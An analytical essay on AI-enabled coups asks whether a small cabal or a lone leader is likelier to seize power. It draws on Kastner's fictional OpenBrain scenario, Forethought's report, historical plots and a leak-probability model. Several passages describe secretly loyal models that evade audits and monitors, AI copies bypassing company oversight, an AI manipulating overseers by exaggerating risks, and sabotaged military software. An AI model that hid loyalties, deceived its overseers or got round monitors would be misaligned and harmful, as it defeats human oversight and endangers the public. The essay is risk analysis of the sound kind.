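# Seizing control of advanced AI: how the risk from a small group differs from the risk from a single leader

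## One usurper or several: the question and its terms

A coup is an illegal seizure of power over a state, usually by people who already hold some office in it. In a military coup, officers use troops to remove the government. In a self-coup, the person who already holds the highest office takes unlawful power, typically by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists until little remains to check the executive. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) reports more than 200 successful coups by force or the threat of force between 1950 and 2010. Such coups have been rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

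An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI systems do work that would otherwise need many human supporters. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* uses the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, to show how many people a large project can need. The leaders of a project that size have to convince their staff that the work is at least acceptable. AI workers may not need convincing, so the number of people who must knowingly agree to a plot could fall to a handful, or to one.

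Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* is a fictional scenario about a chief executive who secretly makes his company's AI systems serve him. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in October 2025. In a footnote, Kastner asks whether a takeover by a small group is more likely than one by a "lone wolf", and answers "maybe".

He thinks so because more conspirators have more accounts, permissions and areas of authority to exploit between them. Everyone who joins is also one fewer person who might raise the alarm. The chief executive could recruit the chief security officer and the head of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), or a team of devoted junior staff. Davidson made a similar point in a podcast interview, Filan (2025), *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He said the ideal coalition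 inside an AI company would combine the team that shapes a model's goals with the team that tests for hidden goals. But he added that the first team could manage alone if it could read the second team's test code, since it could then train the model to pass.

On the other side, Kastner notes that powerful AI may largely remove the need for human allies. He also thinks that many of today's most prominent authoritarian regimes look more like one-person takeovers than small-group conspiracies, even where the dictator used people who knew little of the overall plan. This evidence may deserve only limited weight, because it describes who rules now. A regime under one person may have begun with several conspirators, one of whom later pushed out the rest.

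Kastner reports the AI Futures Project team's guesses of the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, which run from 2% to 20% on the condition that AI systems do not themselves take over. Someone who gives AI takeover an even chance would have to halve those figures to get an overall probability. Kastner adds that the probability grows if one includes a cabal, but he does not say by how much, and the size of the increase would show how the two risks compare. A forecaster who went from 10% to 12% would think the lone executive five times as likely as the cabal, while one who went from 10% to 30% would think the cabal twice as likely. Kastner calls the figures guesses and gives no calculation behind them, and the tenfold spread within one team also suggests treating them as guesses.

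Davidson's estimate covers plots of any size. He told Filan he would put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the figure "very made up". He reasoned roughly that a couple of the necessary steps might each have a 40% chance, which gives a 16% chance of both. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company and a head of state are separate routes to a coup.

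### What would take the place of supporters

Forethought identifies three risk factors, each of which removes some need for human help.

An AI system has a singular loyalty when it openly obeys one person or a few people over the law and institutions. Suppose military officials, under pressure from a rival power, buy robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances, the robots will carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. None of this requires secrecy, and a head of state can argue in public that a commander-in-chief is ordinarily entitled to such obedience.

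A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its stated users. Forethought's example is a chief executive who has replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and this continues until the armed forces are using systems that answer to the executive. The difficulty with this plan is technical. Davidson pointed out to Filan that a company cannot be sure what tests outsiders will run, and that someone might discover the loyalty years later in a stored copy of the model.

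Exclusive access means that a few people can use the most capable AI systems when nobody else has comparable ones. In one of Forethought's stories, a government restricts the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small circle of senior officials, including the president. When the legislature opposes him, the president uses those capabilities to hack the army's robots. He disables some and uses the others to impose martial law. Such access could also arise without anybody planning it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced systems will first run inside the companies that develop them, where some individuals have privileged access, and that this could let power build up undetected.

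The factors also reinforce one another, since openly obedient systems can install secret loyalties in later ones. None of this makes a coup inevitable. 80,000 Hours lists several ways power might stay spread out. For instance, the gains from automating AI research may be too weak to give anyone a lasting lead, or a would-be usurper may hold back for fear that the AI systems will turn on them.

Forethought mostly treats "a small group—or even just one person" as a single category. That is reasonable when the aim is to show that very few people might suffice, but it leaves Kastner's question open. Five of the report's short stories end in a seizure of power. In four of them the winner is one person (a project director, a president, a chief executive and another head of state), and in the fifth several officers act together. Forethought chose these stories as illustrations, so the count is better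 evidence of what comes readily to mind than of what is likely.

The technology itself may favour a single leader, though. A system loyal to one person needs only that person's instructions. If it is loyal to three, somebody has to decide in advance what it does when they disagree, and whoever writes that rule has an advantage over the other two.

All three risk factors depend on AI far more capable than anything that existed when Forethought published in April 2025. AI has become better at hacking since then. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, defends Anthropic's decision to limit access to its Mythos model and predicts that competitors' models, and eventually open models that anyone can download, will have comparable hacking capabilities. This forecast about hacking tools does not show that present systems could stage a coup.

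### Who belongs to the plot

A cabal is two or more people who knowingly plan together to seize power and expect to share it. In a single-leader takeover, one person plans to seize power for themselves, even if others help. An unwitting helper, someone who assists a plot without knowing its aim, is not a member of a cabal. Neither is an AI system, however much of the work it does.

These definitions are harder to apply than to state. Imagine a prime minister who plans to stay in office after losing an election. She asks a procurement official to hurry an order of patrol robots and a government lawyer to write a memorandum on emergency powers. Both think they are preparing for riots. On election night the robots surround parliament on her orders. She needed both men's help, but this is still a single-leader takeover because they were unwitting helpers. Suppose instead that the lawyer guessed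 the truth halfway through and kept quiet to protect his job. He is no longer unwitting, but it remains a single-leader takeover because he planned nothing with her and expects no share of power. If she had promised him the justice ministry and a say in how they would govern, and he had helped to choose the night, they would be a cabal.

Whether a takeover counts as the work of a group or an individual can also depend on when it is classified. Suppose three executives agree to take over a government together and divide its ministries among themselves. They succeed, but only one of them holds the credentials that control the AI systems, and eighteen months later he has the other two arrested. The executives were a cabal before the takeover, but by its second year the country has a single dictator. Both descriptions are correct for their dates, so a tally of coups by groups and coups by individuals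 will vary with the date the person counting uses.

The number of people who take part in a plot may also differ from the number it needs. The minimum coalition is the smallest set of people whose active cooperation a seizure of power requires. The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos* argues that the spread of hacking abilities like those of Mythos will shrink the coalition needed for targeted political disruption. This is an opinion about disruption, which falls short of ruling a country. If it also held for coups, and the minimum fell to one, lone usurpers would become possible, but people might still act in groups for reassurance or because each distrusts what the others would do alone.

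### Forming the plot, carrying it out, holding power

Because the answer can change over the life of a plot, it makes sense to compare groups and individuals separately at three stages.

Forming the plot covers everything up to the first irreversible act. Someone has to want power enough to break the law for it, and a cabal also has to find partners without exposing itself. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this stage could favour the individual. Suppose ten people have the access a coup would need, and each independently has a 5% chance of being willing. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance that at least two are willing is about 9%, and those two must still find each other safely. Independence is the weak assumption, because colleagues influence one another. A person who would never start a plot might join one, or might talk a friend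 out of it. The gap narrows if willingness spreads easily within a group, and it widens if one person's misgivings tend to stop everyone.

The execution phase of the plot lasts from the first open or irreversible step until rivals stop resisting. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explained to Filan that a military coup works by creating a shared expectation that it will succeed. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most will go along with whoever seems to be winning. That is why plotters seize radio stations, and why a tenth of an army can prevail over a majority that dislikes them but does not know its own strength. Davidson thinks a coup might similarly succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis.

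A cabal has an advantage over a single leader in that several well-known generals standing together make a more convincing show of support than one does. AI could fake that show of support. In the one Forethought story with a group of plotters, the officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses and have it tell everyone at once that the coup already has broad backing. A single officer with the same access could perhaps do the same.

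Holding power is the stage after resistance ends, when the members of a cabal must decide how to share it. They may form a junta, a small committee, usually of officers, that rules jointly after a coup. A junta can last if it is a self-enforcing coalition, meaning that no subgroup is both strong enough to expel the rest and stable once it has done so. Otherwise it is open to personalisation, in which one member takes decisions and appointments away from the others.

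Past rulers of both kinds also had to keep a good part of society working for them. Davidson gave Filan the example of a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic regime because dissatisfaction was so widespread. With sufficiently capable AI, a ruler might replace the people who refuse to cooperate. Forethought adds that a coup leader who began with human backers could later replace all of them, even the closest allies, with loyal AI systems. A cabal member who foresaw this would have good reason to care, well before the coup, about whose orders those systems would follow.

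## A chief executive and his AI systems: a scenario from 2025

Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project begins in July 2027 at OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the world in AI. Copies of its model Agent-3 already do most of the company's research. The chief executive founded OpenBrain in the hope that AI would cure cancer and fix the climate, and he still believes in this, but he also likes being in control. He expects the government to panic before long and nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or misuse its AI for political ends, so he has both high-minded and selfish reasons to keep the government out.

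He wonders whether he could make OpenBrain's AI systems secretly loyal to himself. He lacks the technical skill, and he is not comfortable asking his engineers to help with something that might be treason. But he has private access to an unmonitored version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request. Its assessment is that the plan could work. In August he gives the order. He misleads a few compliant employees about why he needs further access, and they grant it. Copies of Agent-3 then bypass the company's oversight and build the secret loyalty into the next model, Agent-4. He has not yet decided whether he will use the loyalty, or for what.

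Later that year, the president creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company representatives, which votes on OpenBrain's decisions and takes away the executive's special access. Some members consider seizing more power for themselves, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the dangers. It also passes its loyalty on to its successor, Agent-5.

OpenBrain's American rivals are three to six months behind. In early 2028, Agent-5 and the committee persuade the government to put all the country's AI computing power into one project to protect the American lead over China. The heads of the rival companies distrust the executive and demand that their own AI systems inspect his. The government agrees, but Agent-5 is by now too capable for weaker systems to find anything. The rivals remain suspicious, and everyone else thinks they are envious.

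By the end of 2028, Agent-5 is used throughout the economy and the government. The military asks it to design software for autonomous weapons, and it leaves weaknesses in the software that the Pentagon misses. It also improves the executive's public image and quietly hampers his opponents. A politician close to the executive wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He replaces the president's other advisers with his own people, and soon Chinese diplomats negotiate with him before their leader holds a ceremonial meeting with the president. Kastner compares him to a shogun ruling behind an emperor.

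The AI Futures Project scenario does not include a military coup. When readers discussed it on the forum LessWrong, Kastner explained that he had written one into an earlier version but dropped it because an AI able to defeat the human military could probably manage something less heavy-handed. As a result, the decisive act comes more than a year before any visible change in who governs. One man can keep a secret for that long fairly easily, but a cabal would find it harder to keep one through a government takeover of the company, a hostile inspection and an election.

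### What has to be true

Kastner makes four assumptions. Alignment works, so AI systems end up with the goals their developers intend. Checking a system's goals is harder than setting them, so nobody catches the plot. One company in one country has a commanding lead. The chief executive is hungry for power and takes it when he gets the chance. Kastner leaves readers to judge whether this last assumption is plausible.

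He admits to some tension between the first two, because if nobody can tell what goals a system has, its developers can't tell whether they have set the right ones. Davidson's interview with Filan contains a possible answer. A company might have much better tests than any outside auditor. It could train a system to pass the auditors' tests, then check the system's real goals with tests that weren't used in training. The goals would then be hard to detect only for outsiders.

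*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that it is already possible to train secret loyalties into open models in a way that escapes black-box audits, in which the tester sees a model's answers but not its inner workings. These results are proofs of concept, and an auditor with access to the model itself and its training records would have more evidence to work with. In 2025, Davidson thought a company would find it very hard to get away with a secret loyalty using the AI of the time, because the models were unreliable and their personalities haphazard.

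A cabal would also depend on alignment working, and its system would have to serve several people. This may not add much technical difficulty. When a reader asked about aligning a superintelligence to one person, the AI Futures Project replied that this probably already includes the hard part of the problem, because nobody knows how to do even that.

The other assumptions change more. If the people who run the company's tests belong to the cabal, the AI systems' loyalty only has to be hidden from outsiders. If the cabal includes the heads of two or three leading companies, no single company needs a commanding lead, although each head would have to trust the others with a share in the winning system. Only one member has to want to rule, as Kastner's executive does, and the rest have to be willing to accept a share of power.

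### Where the executive depends on other people

The executive needs several things he cannot provide alone. The table sets out who provides each of them in the story.

| What he needs | Who provides it | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Copies of Agent-3 | AI |
| Access rights | Compliant security and alignment staff, in addition to his own permissions | Unwitting helpers |
| Silence | AI staff that obey him, and employees who do not know what they have helped with | AI and unwitting helpers |
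| A harmless committee | Agent-4, which advises its members | AI |
| The end of rival projects | The president and the committee, after lobbying by Agent-5 | Unwitting helpers |
| Weapons he could turn on the state | Agent-5, at the military's request | AI and unwitting helpers |
| Political office | A president with close ties to him | Probably an unwitting helper |
| Control of the president's circle | Advisers loyal to him | Perhaps knowing supporters, but only once he is powerful |

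By this count, the chief executive doesn't need anyone to help him knowingly until he has almost won. The count seems least reliable for access rights and political office.

The employees who grant him access work in security and alignment, so they are among the people best able to figure out what he is doing. Kastner makes their ignorance believable by setting the story in a company that never made security a priority, during a spy scare when teams hardly talk to each other. Kastner accepts that a more mature organisation might have had better security. The executive might then have needed real accomplices just to get started.

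Political office is harder to explain. One reader on LessWrong doubted that slightly biased media and a little sabotage could do so much, and guessed that they would multiply the executive's odds of becoming dictator by ten at most. Multiplying the odds by ten would raise his chance from 0.1% to about 1%, or from 10% to about 53%. Kastner replied, in the same AI Futures Project discussion, that the executive is "not some random guy" and starts with power and prestige. The reader answered that if an executive already has a 10% chance without any secret loyalty, that is the bigger worry. Both agreed that an AI with wildly superhuman political skill would probably succeed.

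So the scenario depends on political abilities that no AI has yet shown, at the point where a human partner could help most. An executive who conspired with a president or a leading candidate would not need an AI that can steer an election.

### The same plot with two partners

If the executive took up Kastner's suggestion and recruited the chief security officer and the head of alignment before giving the order in August, these partners would improve his access, his cover and his chances of staying in power. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* identifies this combination as one that puts people in an unusually good position to instil a secret loyalty.

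The security chief can grant access without anyone misleading junior staff, and can decide which alarms to investigate. The head of alignment has routine reasons to be involved in training, so his work on Agent-4 attracts little notice. When the committee revokes the executive's special access, one of the partners may still have his job. Kastner thinks that if the executive also has a devoted following inside the company, much of the work could be done fairly openly, provided the most likely whistleblowers have already been sidelined.

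In the original story, the executive never has to tell another person what he wants. To recruit two partners, he has to tell them, and either could refuse and report him. They will also ask questions he has put off. He can order the training without knowing what he will use it for, but people who risk prison will want to know what they are getting. He might present the plan as protection against nationalisation and leave the rest vague. That would make it easier to agree to, but his partners could back out when they learn the rest.

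A partner may also seize control for himself, and the partners whose help the executive most needs could do so most easily, because the executive can neither do the technical work nor check it. The head of alignment could train Agent-4 to obey the head of alignment and let the executive believe for months that it was obeying him. When Filan asked whether a head of alignment would be in a very good position to attempt his own coup, Davidson pointed instead to the staff who shape a model's goals.

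Once Agent-4 can pass on the loyalty by itself, the executive no longer needs the security chief's permissions or the head of alignment's expertise, which gives the partners their own reason to worry. They might insist on a say in Agent-4's instructions, which would reduce the executive's control. Or they might keep proof of the plot as insurance, and an investigator could find it.

### Fewer accomplices and fewer witnesses

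Automated staff spare a plotter the work of persuading people, and they also reduce the number of witnesses, since each engineer whom Agent-3 replaces would have been one. Forethought makes the same point about weapons, which AI could develop "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow".

This weakens the case for recruiting partners. In an example with invented numbers, 200 human researchers at a company could notice something wrong, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. A lone plotter would face an 87% chance that somebody reports him. Two senior partners who could hide the work from 150 of the researchers would cut that risk to about 51%, even if each had a 10% chance of reporting him when he asked for help. If obedient AI replaced nearly all the researchers, so that only five people could notice anything, his risk alone would be about 5%. Approaching two of those five,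 each with the same 10% chance of reporting him, would raise it to about 21%.

On these numbers, a plotter would do better with partners if the company is full of people, but better alone if it is automated. Kastner's argument that each recruit is one fewer potential whistleblower is strongest early on, when there are many people to hide from. The result depends on the 10%, however, because an executive who already knew that his two colleagues were devoted to him would run little risk by asking them.

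OpenBrain also uses AI systems as monitors, which are supposed to alert human staff to anything suspicious, so automation alone does not let the executive act unobserved. He has to get round the monitors. If somebody else had controlled them, they might have watched him more closely than any group of employees, who get tired.

The coalition may have to grow again when the plot reaches the armed forces. Davidson told Filan that he expects the military to use hundreds of specialised systems in different equipment, rather than have a company's general model control every drone directly. He also expects military contractors to review the designs and security staff to look out for foreign tampering. A company's AI would have to make all these systems obey one person without any reviewer noticing, and Davidson thinks this may be impossible. A partner inside the military's procurement office could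 help, because the people who buy and set up the software have some say in whom it obeys.

### Hacking and the minimum coalition

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that predicts hacking models will shrink the minimum coalition, also describes how a coup might unfold. It begins when a small group gets early or privileged access to such a model. The group finds weak points in politically important infrastructure and times an attack for a moment of crisis, such as a disputed election. The attack damages public trust and makes it harder for institutions to coordinate. The group then uses its connections in politics, the bureaucracy or the security services to claim authority, while the defenders have worse tools and less information.

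The post claims only that Mythos makes the steps up to the attack, which used to need skilled hackers, more plausible. Claiming authority requires people whom officials and soldiers will obey, and a hacking model does not supply them. Two people might be able to shut down a capital's power grid, but the police would still take orders from the government afterwards. The argument therefore supports the claim that a smaller technical team would be enough, but it does little to show that a smaller political coalition would be.

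A commenter on the post, who claims to be a hacker, doubts even the technical part. The commenter thinks that motivated people in their twenties can already break into uncomfortably important systems with ordinary tools, and that the break-in is rarely the pivotal step. If so, a shortage of hackers was probably never what prevented coups. The commenter also argues that a hacking model is most useful to a plotter while few people have it, and that its discoveries lose value quickly once everyone can make them. This would favour someone inside the company that owns the model. Outsiders would have to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate that company, as the post predicts, and this takes more people.

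If machines did the fighting, disrupting a state could bring an attacker closer to ruling it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyber-attack on an automated military can give the attacker control of its forces as well as disable them. He could then force people to obey him, which he could not do just by causing a blackout. He would still have to stop the army's engineers from taking the machines back and find a way to govern, but he might need far fewer people for this than the number of soldiers he would otherwise have had to win over.

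### Whose AI is it?

Kastner points out that an executive who takes power with loyal AI looks, from the outside, just like one whose AI is using him and will turn on him later. The executive cannot inspect his AI's goals, so he may need unreasonable confidence to go ahead. Kastner suggests that this might deter some people from trying.

Filan pressed the same point on Davidson in the interview. He said the head of an AI company already has a comfortable life, so even a 5% chance that the system has goals of its own should deter him. Davidson was not convinced, because a company about to release a powerful model has already accepted some risk of this kind, and he saw no reason why training the model to be loyal to an executive should make it disloyal. Filan answered that a plotter would also have to give the system more power than the company otherwise would. Davidson found this a good and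 somewhat hopeful point, but he expects companies to spread their AI widely anyway.

One LessWrong reader of the AI Futures Project scenario was more worried about the training. A secretly loyal model has to hide its loyalty from its monitors and pass it on to its successor, and a model that can secretly give its successor one goal can probably give it another. If this is right, the executive's risk grows with each generation of models. He has no direct way to check that Agent-5 has the goals Agent-4 was supposed to have.

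A participant in a discussion of Forethought's report observed that he also can't easily ask people to keep watch for him, since most of them would oppose what he is doing. Even if he wins power, he might not keep it. Another participant suggested that AI systems might leave a human leader in place only as long as he was useful to them.

A partner who knows about the plot, such as the head of alignment, could ease this doubt by examining Agent-4 for signs of disloyalty and reporting honestly on what he finds, which no unwitting employee can do. This help may not last, because by the time of Agent-5, humans probably can no longer check the system.

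But partners also give the executive more reason to doubt Agent-4's loyalty. It might be loyal to him, to itself or to the head of alignment. It might even be loyal to a foreign government. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert access to the leading companies by the time AI research is automated. A disloyal system could also set the partners against each other. In Kastner's story, Agent-4 manages ambitious committee members by exaggerating the risks of acting, and the same method might work on three conspirators who already have reason to distrust one another.

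The executive should want the head of alignment's help only if it reduces the risk of betrayal by the AI more than it adds a risk of betrayal by the head of alignment. If there is a 5% chance that the AI has goals of its own, which is Filan's figure, and the head of alignment would catch half of such cases in time, his help lowers the danger from the AI by 2.5 percentage points. The executive is therefore safer without him if there is more than about a 2.5% chance that the head of alignment would redirect the system to himself. The partners face a less attractive gamble than an executive acting alone, because each runs the same risk from a disloyal AI for only a share of the power.

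## The Gunpowder Plot of 1605: what each recruit adds and what each one risks

Starting in 1604, Robert Catesby, an English Catholic gentleman, trusted twelve people over twenty months with a plan to overthrow the government. He wanted to blow up the House of Lords at the State Opening of Parliament, when King James I, the bishops, the senior judges and most of the Protestant nobility would be inside. A revolt in the Midlands would then capture the king's nine-year-old daughter, Elizabeth, whom the plotters would make a figurehead queen. They had picked the Earl of Northumberland to govern for her as regent, most likely without telling him. The plotters were a cabal in a loose sense, since they meant to decide together who would rule, even if they claimed no offices for themselves.

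Catesby first told Thomas Wintour and John Wright about the plot in February 1604. Wintour went to Flanders to ask about Spanish support and came back with Guy Fawkes, a soldier with ten years' experience. Thomas Percy, Wright's brother-in-law, joined a few weeks later. On 20 May the five men met in a private room, probably at an inn off the Strand in London, and swore secrecy on a prayer book.

These five could probably have managed the explosion by themselves. In June, Percy's patron, Northumberland, appointed him to the king's bodyguard, which gave him a reason to rent a house beside Parliament. Fawkes took charge of the house under a false name, posing as Percy's servant. The following March, when the group was already growing, the plotters leased a storeroom directly beneath the House of Lords.

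| Joined | Recruit | What he supplied |
|---|---|---|
| October 1604 | Robert Keyes | Care of the house across the river where the plotters kept their gunpowder |
| December 1604 | Thomas Bates, Catesby's servant | His silence, after he found out by accident |
| March 1605 | Robert Wintour | Money and a country house near Worcester |
| March 1605 | John Grant | A house near Stratford and supplies for the revolt |
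| March 1605 | Christopher Wright | Experience of an earlier rebellion |
| September 1605 | Ambrose Rookwood | A stable of horses and a rented house near Stratford |
| Autumn 1605 | Sir Everard Digby | A promise of £1,500 and a "hunting party" to seize Elizabeth |
| October 1605 | Francis Tresham | £100, after he refused Catesby £2,000 and the use of his house |

Most of the later recruits were needed for the revolt. One man could light a fuse, but capturing a princess and starting uprisings in several counties required horses, houses and money. Killing the king therefore required far fewer people than replacing him.

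Delay also made the group larger. Parliament was due to meet in February 1605, when there were seven plotters, but fear of plague postponed the opening to October and then to 5 November, and six more men joined in the meantime. Percy fell behind with the rent, and some of the gunpowder decayed, so the plotters had to bring in more powder. Digby and Tresham were rich, and Catesby asked both for help in the last weeks.

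Catesby had a different reason for recruiting Bates, who already knew too much about the plot and might have revealed it. This fits Kastner's argument that each person who joins is one fewer who might raise the alarm. As far as anyone knows, Bates kept quiet until the plot collapsed.

### The letter to Lord Monteagle

On 26 October, twelve days after Tresham joined, a stranger on the road handed a letter for Lord Monteagle to one of his servants. Monteagle was a Catholic peer who expected to attend the opening of Parliament. The unnamed writer advised him to find an excuse to stay away, because Parliament would receive "a terrible blow" without seeing who had struck it. Monteagle took the letter to Robert Cecil, Earl of Salisbury, the king's chief minister. Salisbury had already heard that something was being planned, and he waited. The king read the letter on 1 November and guessed that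 it referred to gunpowder. On the evening of 4 November, searchers found Fawkes beneath the House of Lords with 36 barrels of gunpowder.

Another of Monteagle's servants, who had family ties to the Wright brothers, warned Catesby about the letter. Catesby and Thomas Wintour confronted Tresham, who convinced them that he had not written it and urged them to give up the plot, but they went ahead. After Fawkes's arrest, most of the others fled towards the Midlands, trying to find supporters on the way, and a sheriff's men killed Catesby and several companions in a gunfight.

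The letter survives in Britain's National Archives, but nobody has established who wrote it. Tresham is an obvious suspect because he was the newest member, had refused most of what Catesby asked of him, and was Monteagle's brother-in-law. He died in the Tower of London in December, before the trial. But his recent arrival is weaker evidence than it looks, because October was also when the plotters settled the details and worried about who would be in the chamber. Percy was anxious about Northumberland. Keyes wanted to warn Lord Mordaunt, his wife's employer, and Catesby mocked him for it. The plotters also mentioned Monteagle among the peers they hoped to spare.

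The writer may not have been one of the thirteen plotters. Some of the plotters' wives suspected what was coming, and two Jesuit priests had learned of the plot, one of them through Catesby's confession. A smaller group would have had fewer wives, confessors and endangered friends, but it still might not have kept the secret.

### Whom to tell, and when

About ninety years earlier, the Florentine political writer Machiavelli had devoted a long chapter of *Discourses of Niccolo Machiavelli* (book III, chapter 6) to conspiracies. Catesby ignored most of its advice. Machiavelli thought that plotters are in danger before the deed, during it and afterwards. A man who plots alone avoids the first danger, because nobody else knows enough to betray him to the prince, but he is at risk when he acts. Machiavelli believed that many people could get close enough to stab a ruler, but that few try and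 nearly all who try die in the attempt, so a lone attacker may change who rules without taking power himself.

When several people plot, the secret can get out through treachery, carelessness or a good guess. Machiavelli thought a plotter might find one or two friends who would risk death for him, but not many. Recruiting a malcontent is no safer, because he can trade the secret for whatever he wants. Machiavelli's example of a good guess is a man in a conspiracy against the emperor Nero who made his will, freed his slaves, ordered bandages and had a servant sharpen an old dagger. The servant guessed from these preparations that there was a plot. The authorities then questioned the man and a fellow conspirator about a long private talk between them, and their stories did not match. Machiavelli considered discovery unavoidable once more than three or four people knew.

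Machiavelli's main remedy is to tell accomplices only when it is time to act. Nelematus, who wanted to kill the tyrant of Epirus, invited friends and relatives to his house and urged them to join him. When several asked for time to think, he had his slaves lock the doors and told the guests to swear to act at once, or he would hand them all to the tyrant. They swore, went out and succeeded. If a plotter must tell somebody earlier, Machiavelli advises telling one person of long-proven loyalty and putting nothing in writing, so that any accusation is one man's word against another's. A Roman commander named Plautianus gave his chosen assassin a written order, and the man used it to convict him.

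Machiavelli claimed that plots which followed the last-minute rule had all succeeded, but he chose the examples. The rule also suits a stabbing better than a bombing, since Catesby needed time to collect 36 barrels of gunpowder. In an AI-enabled coup, it might work for a general whose only task is to keep his troops in barracks for one night, but not for the head of alignment in Kastner's scenario, whose part in training a secretly loyal model would take months.

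More accomplices also make it harder to change the plan. In Florence in 1478, the Pazzi family and their allies meant to kill Lorenzo and Giuliano de' Medici at a dinner. When they learned that Giuliano would not attend, they moved the attack to the cathedral. One of the chosen killers refused to commit murder in a church, and his replacements failed to kill Lorenzo. False alarms are also more likely when many people know of a plot. On the morning of Caesar's murder, the conspirators nearly struck early because they saw a fellow conspirator in a long conversation with him and feared betrayal.

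All this concerns plots against a prince. Machiavelli thought the early danger mostly disappears in plots against a republic, because an ambitious citizen can work towards sole power without revealing his purpose. If a law gets in his way, he can wait and try another route. Pandolfo Petrucci of Siena accepted command of the guard on the main square, which others had turned down, and before long he ruled the city. Machiavelli found few or no such plots that the authorities had crushed at the planning stage. Those that failed did so later, when the plotter's forces were too small.

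Kastner's executive is more like Petrucci than an assassin. For years, his plot looks like an ordinary career. Machiavelli thought the main obstacle for a lone citizen was that he usually lacked the necessary forces. Loyal AI systems would remove that obstacle if they could supply those forces.

### A formula for leaks

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate the probability that a conspiracy will be discovered. He was arguing against theories such as a faked moon landing, which would need huge numbers of people to keep quiet. He assumed that each of N conspirators has the same small probability p of giving the secret away in any year, by accident or on purpose, and that one leak exposes the whole conspiracy.

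The chance that all N keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that somebody leaks is φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats φ as the rate at which leaks arrive, in the way that a physicist treats radioactive decay. The probability that the plot has failed after t years is then

L = 1 − e^(−tφ).

To estimate p, he took three secrets that had come out and assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it happened. The American surveillance programme PRISM stayed secret for about six years, and he counted all 30,000 staff of the National Security Agency as knowing about it, which gives a leak rate of about 4 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee experiment, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate, assuming 6,700 people knew and it stayed secret for 25 years. A scandal over bad forensic science at the FBI,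 which 500 people kept secret for six years, gives about 245 in a million.

Grimes used the lowest leak rate, to favor the conspirators. Even so, he found that a secret shared by more than about 2,500 people has over a 5% chance of coming out within five years. His model gives small groups almost no risk of exposure. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calculated that it would take about 7,327 years for 100 conspirators to face a 95% chance of exposure.

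The same formula gives Catesby's group, thirteen men keeping a secret from May 1604 to October 1605, less than a 0.5% chance of a leak, even at the FBI rate. If one of them wrote to Monteagle, either something very unlikely happened or the rate is wrong for such plots. Treating the Gunpowder Plot as Grimes treated his three cases gives a leak rate of about 5% per person per year, some 200 times the FBI figure. One plot is a poor basis for an estimate, but unlike Grimes's cases, this one was a small plot to seize power.

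A leak rate estimated from exposed secrets is probably too high, because the sample leaves out secrets that were kept. Hagen (2022) makes this objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, and Grimes had conceded that it might apply. Hagen also objects to counting everyone in an institution as a conspirator, which makes the rate too low. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, the rate would be 100 times higher. Nobody knows which of the two errors is larger.

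Hagen discusses another objection, from the philosopher M Dentith, who pointed out that the people who exposed Grimes's three secrets were not conspirators. Frederic Whitehurst, for instance, reported fraud at the FBI laboratory but had taken no part in it. Hagen replies that they were still insiders of the institutions. But the difference between insiders and conspirators matters when comparing one plotter with several. A rate based on people like Whitehurst describes the witnesses around a plot, and a lone plotter has witnesses too. It gives little idea of how often accomplices betray each other.

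Leaks don't always expose a secret, either. An AT&T technician alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, and Hagen notes that little came of it. Edward Snowden had more effect in 2013 because he brought proof. A plotter needs lasting secrecy even less, since he only has to keep anyone from acting on a report until the coup is over. But James's government acted on an anonymous letter that offered no proof.

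The original equation also wrongly applied the final number of members to the whole period, even when membership changed. For a group that grew from five to thirteen, it would have counted all thirteen from the first day. If conspirators died, the probability that the secret had ever leaked could appear to fall, which is impossible. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced tφ with the sum of the risk at each moment, ∫φ(t)dt, and said his conclusions stood because they assumed constant membership. He used the corrected form again in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021).

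Both versions assume that each member's silence is independent of everyone else's. Grimes acknowledged leaving out how conspirators affect one another. An oath or a threat can keep a frightened man quiet, while one member's doubts can unsettle the rest. If leaks tend to come in bunches, with several members wanting to talk at the same moment and none at other times, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the formula gives for the same average rate.

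### One willing insider, or two

Grimes's model starts with a complete group, but a cabal first has to find its members, and this step may matter more when the numbers are small. The table extends the earlier example of ten insiders to groups of other sizes. It keeps the assumption that each insider has an independent 5% chance of being willing to attempt a coup, where the 5% is an invented figure.

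| Insiders | At least one willing | At least two | At least three | One or more, relative to two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 10 times as likely |
| 10 | 40% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 4.7 times |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 7.5% | 2.4 times |
| 50 | 92% | 72% | 46% | 1.3 times |

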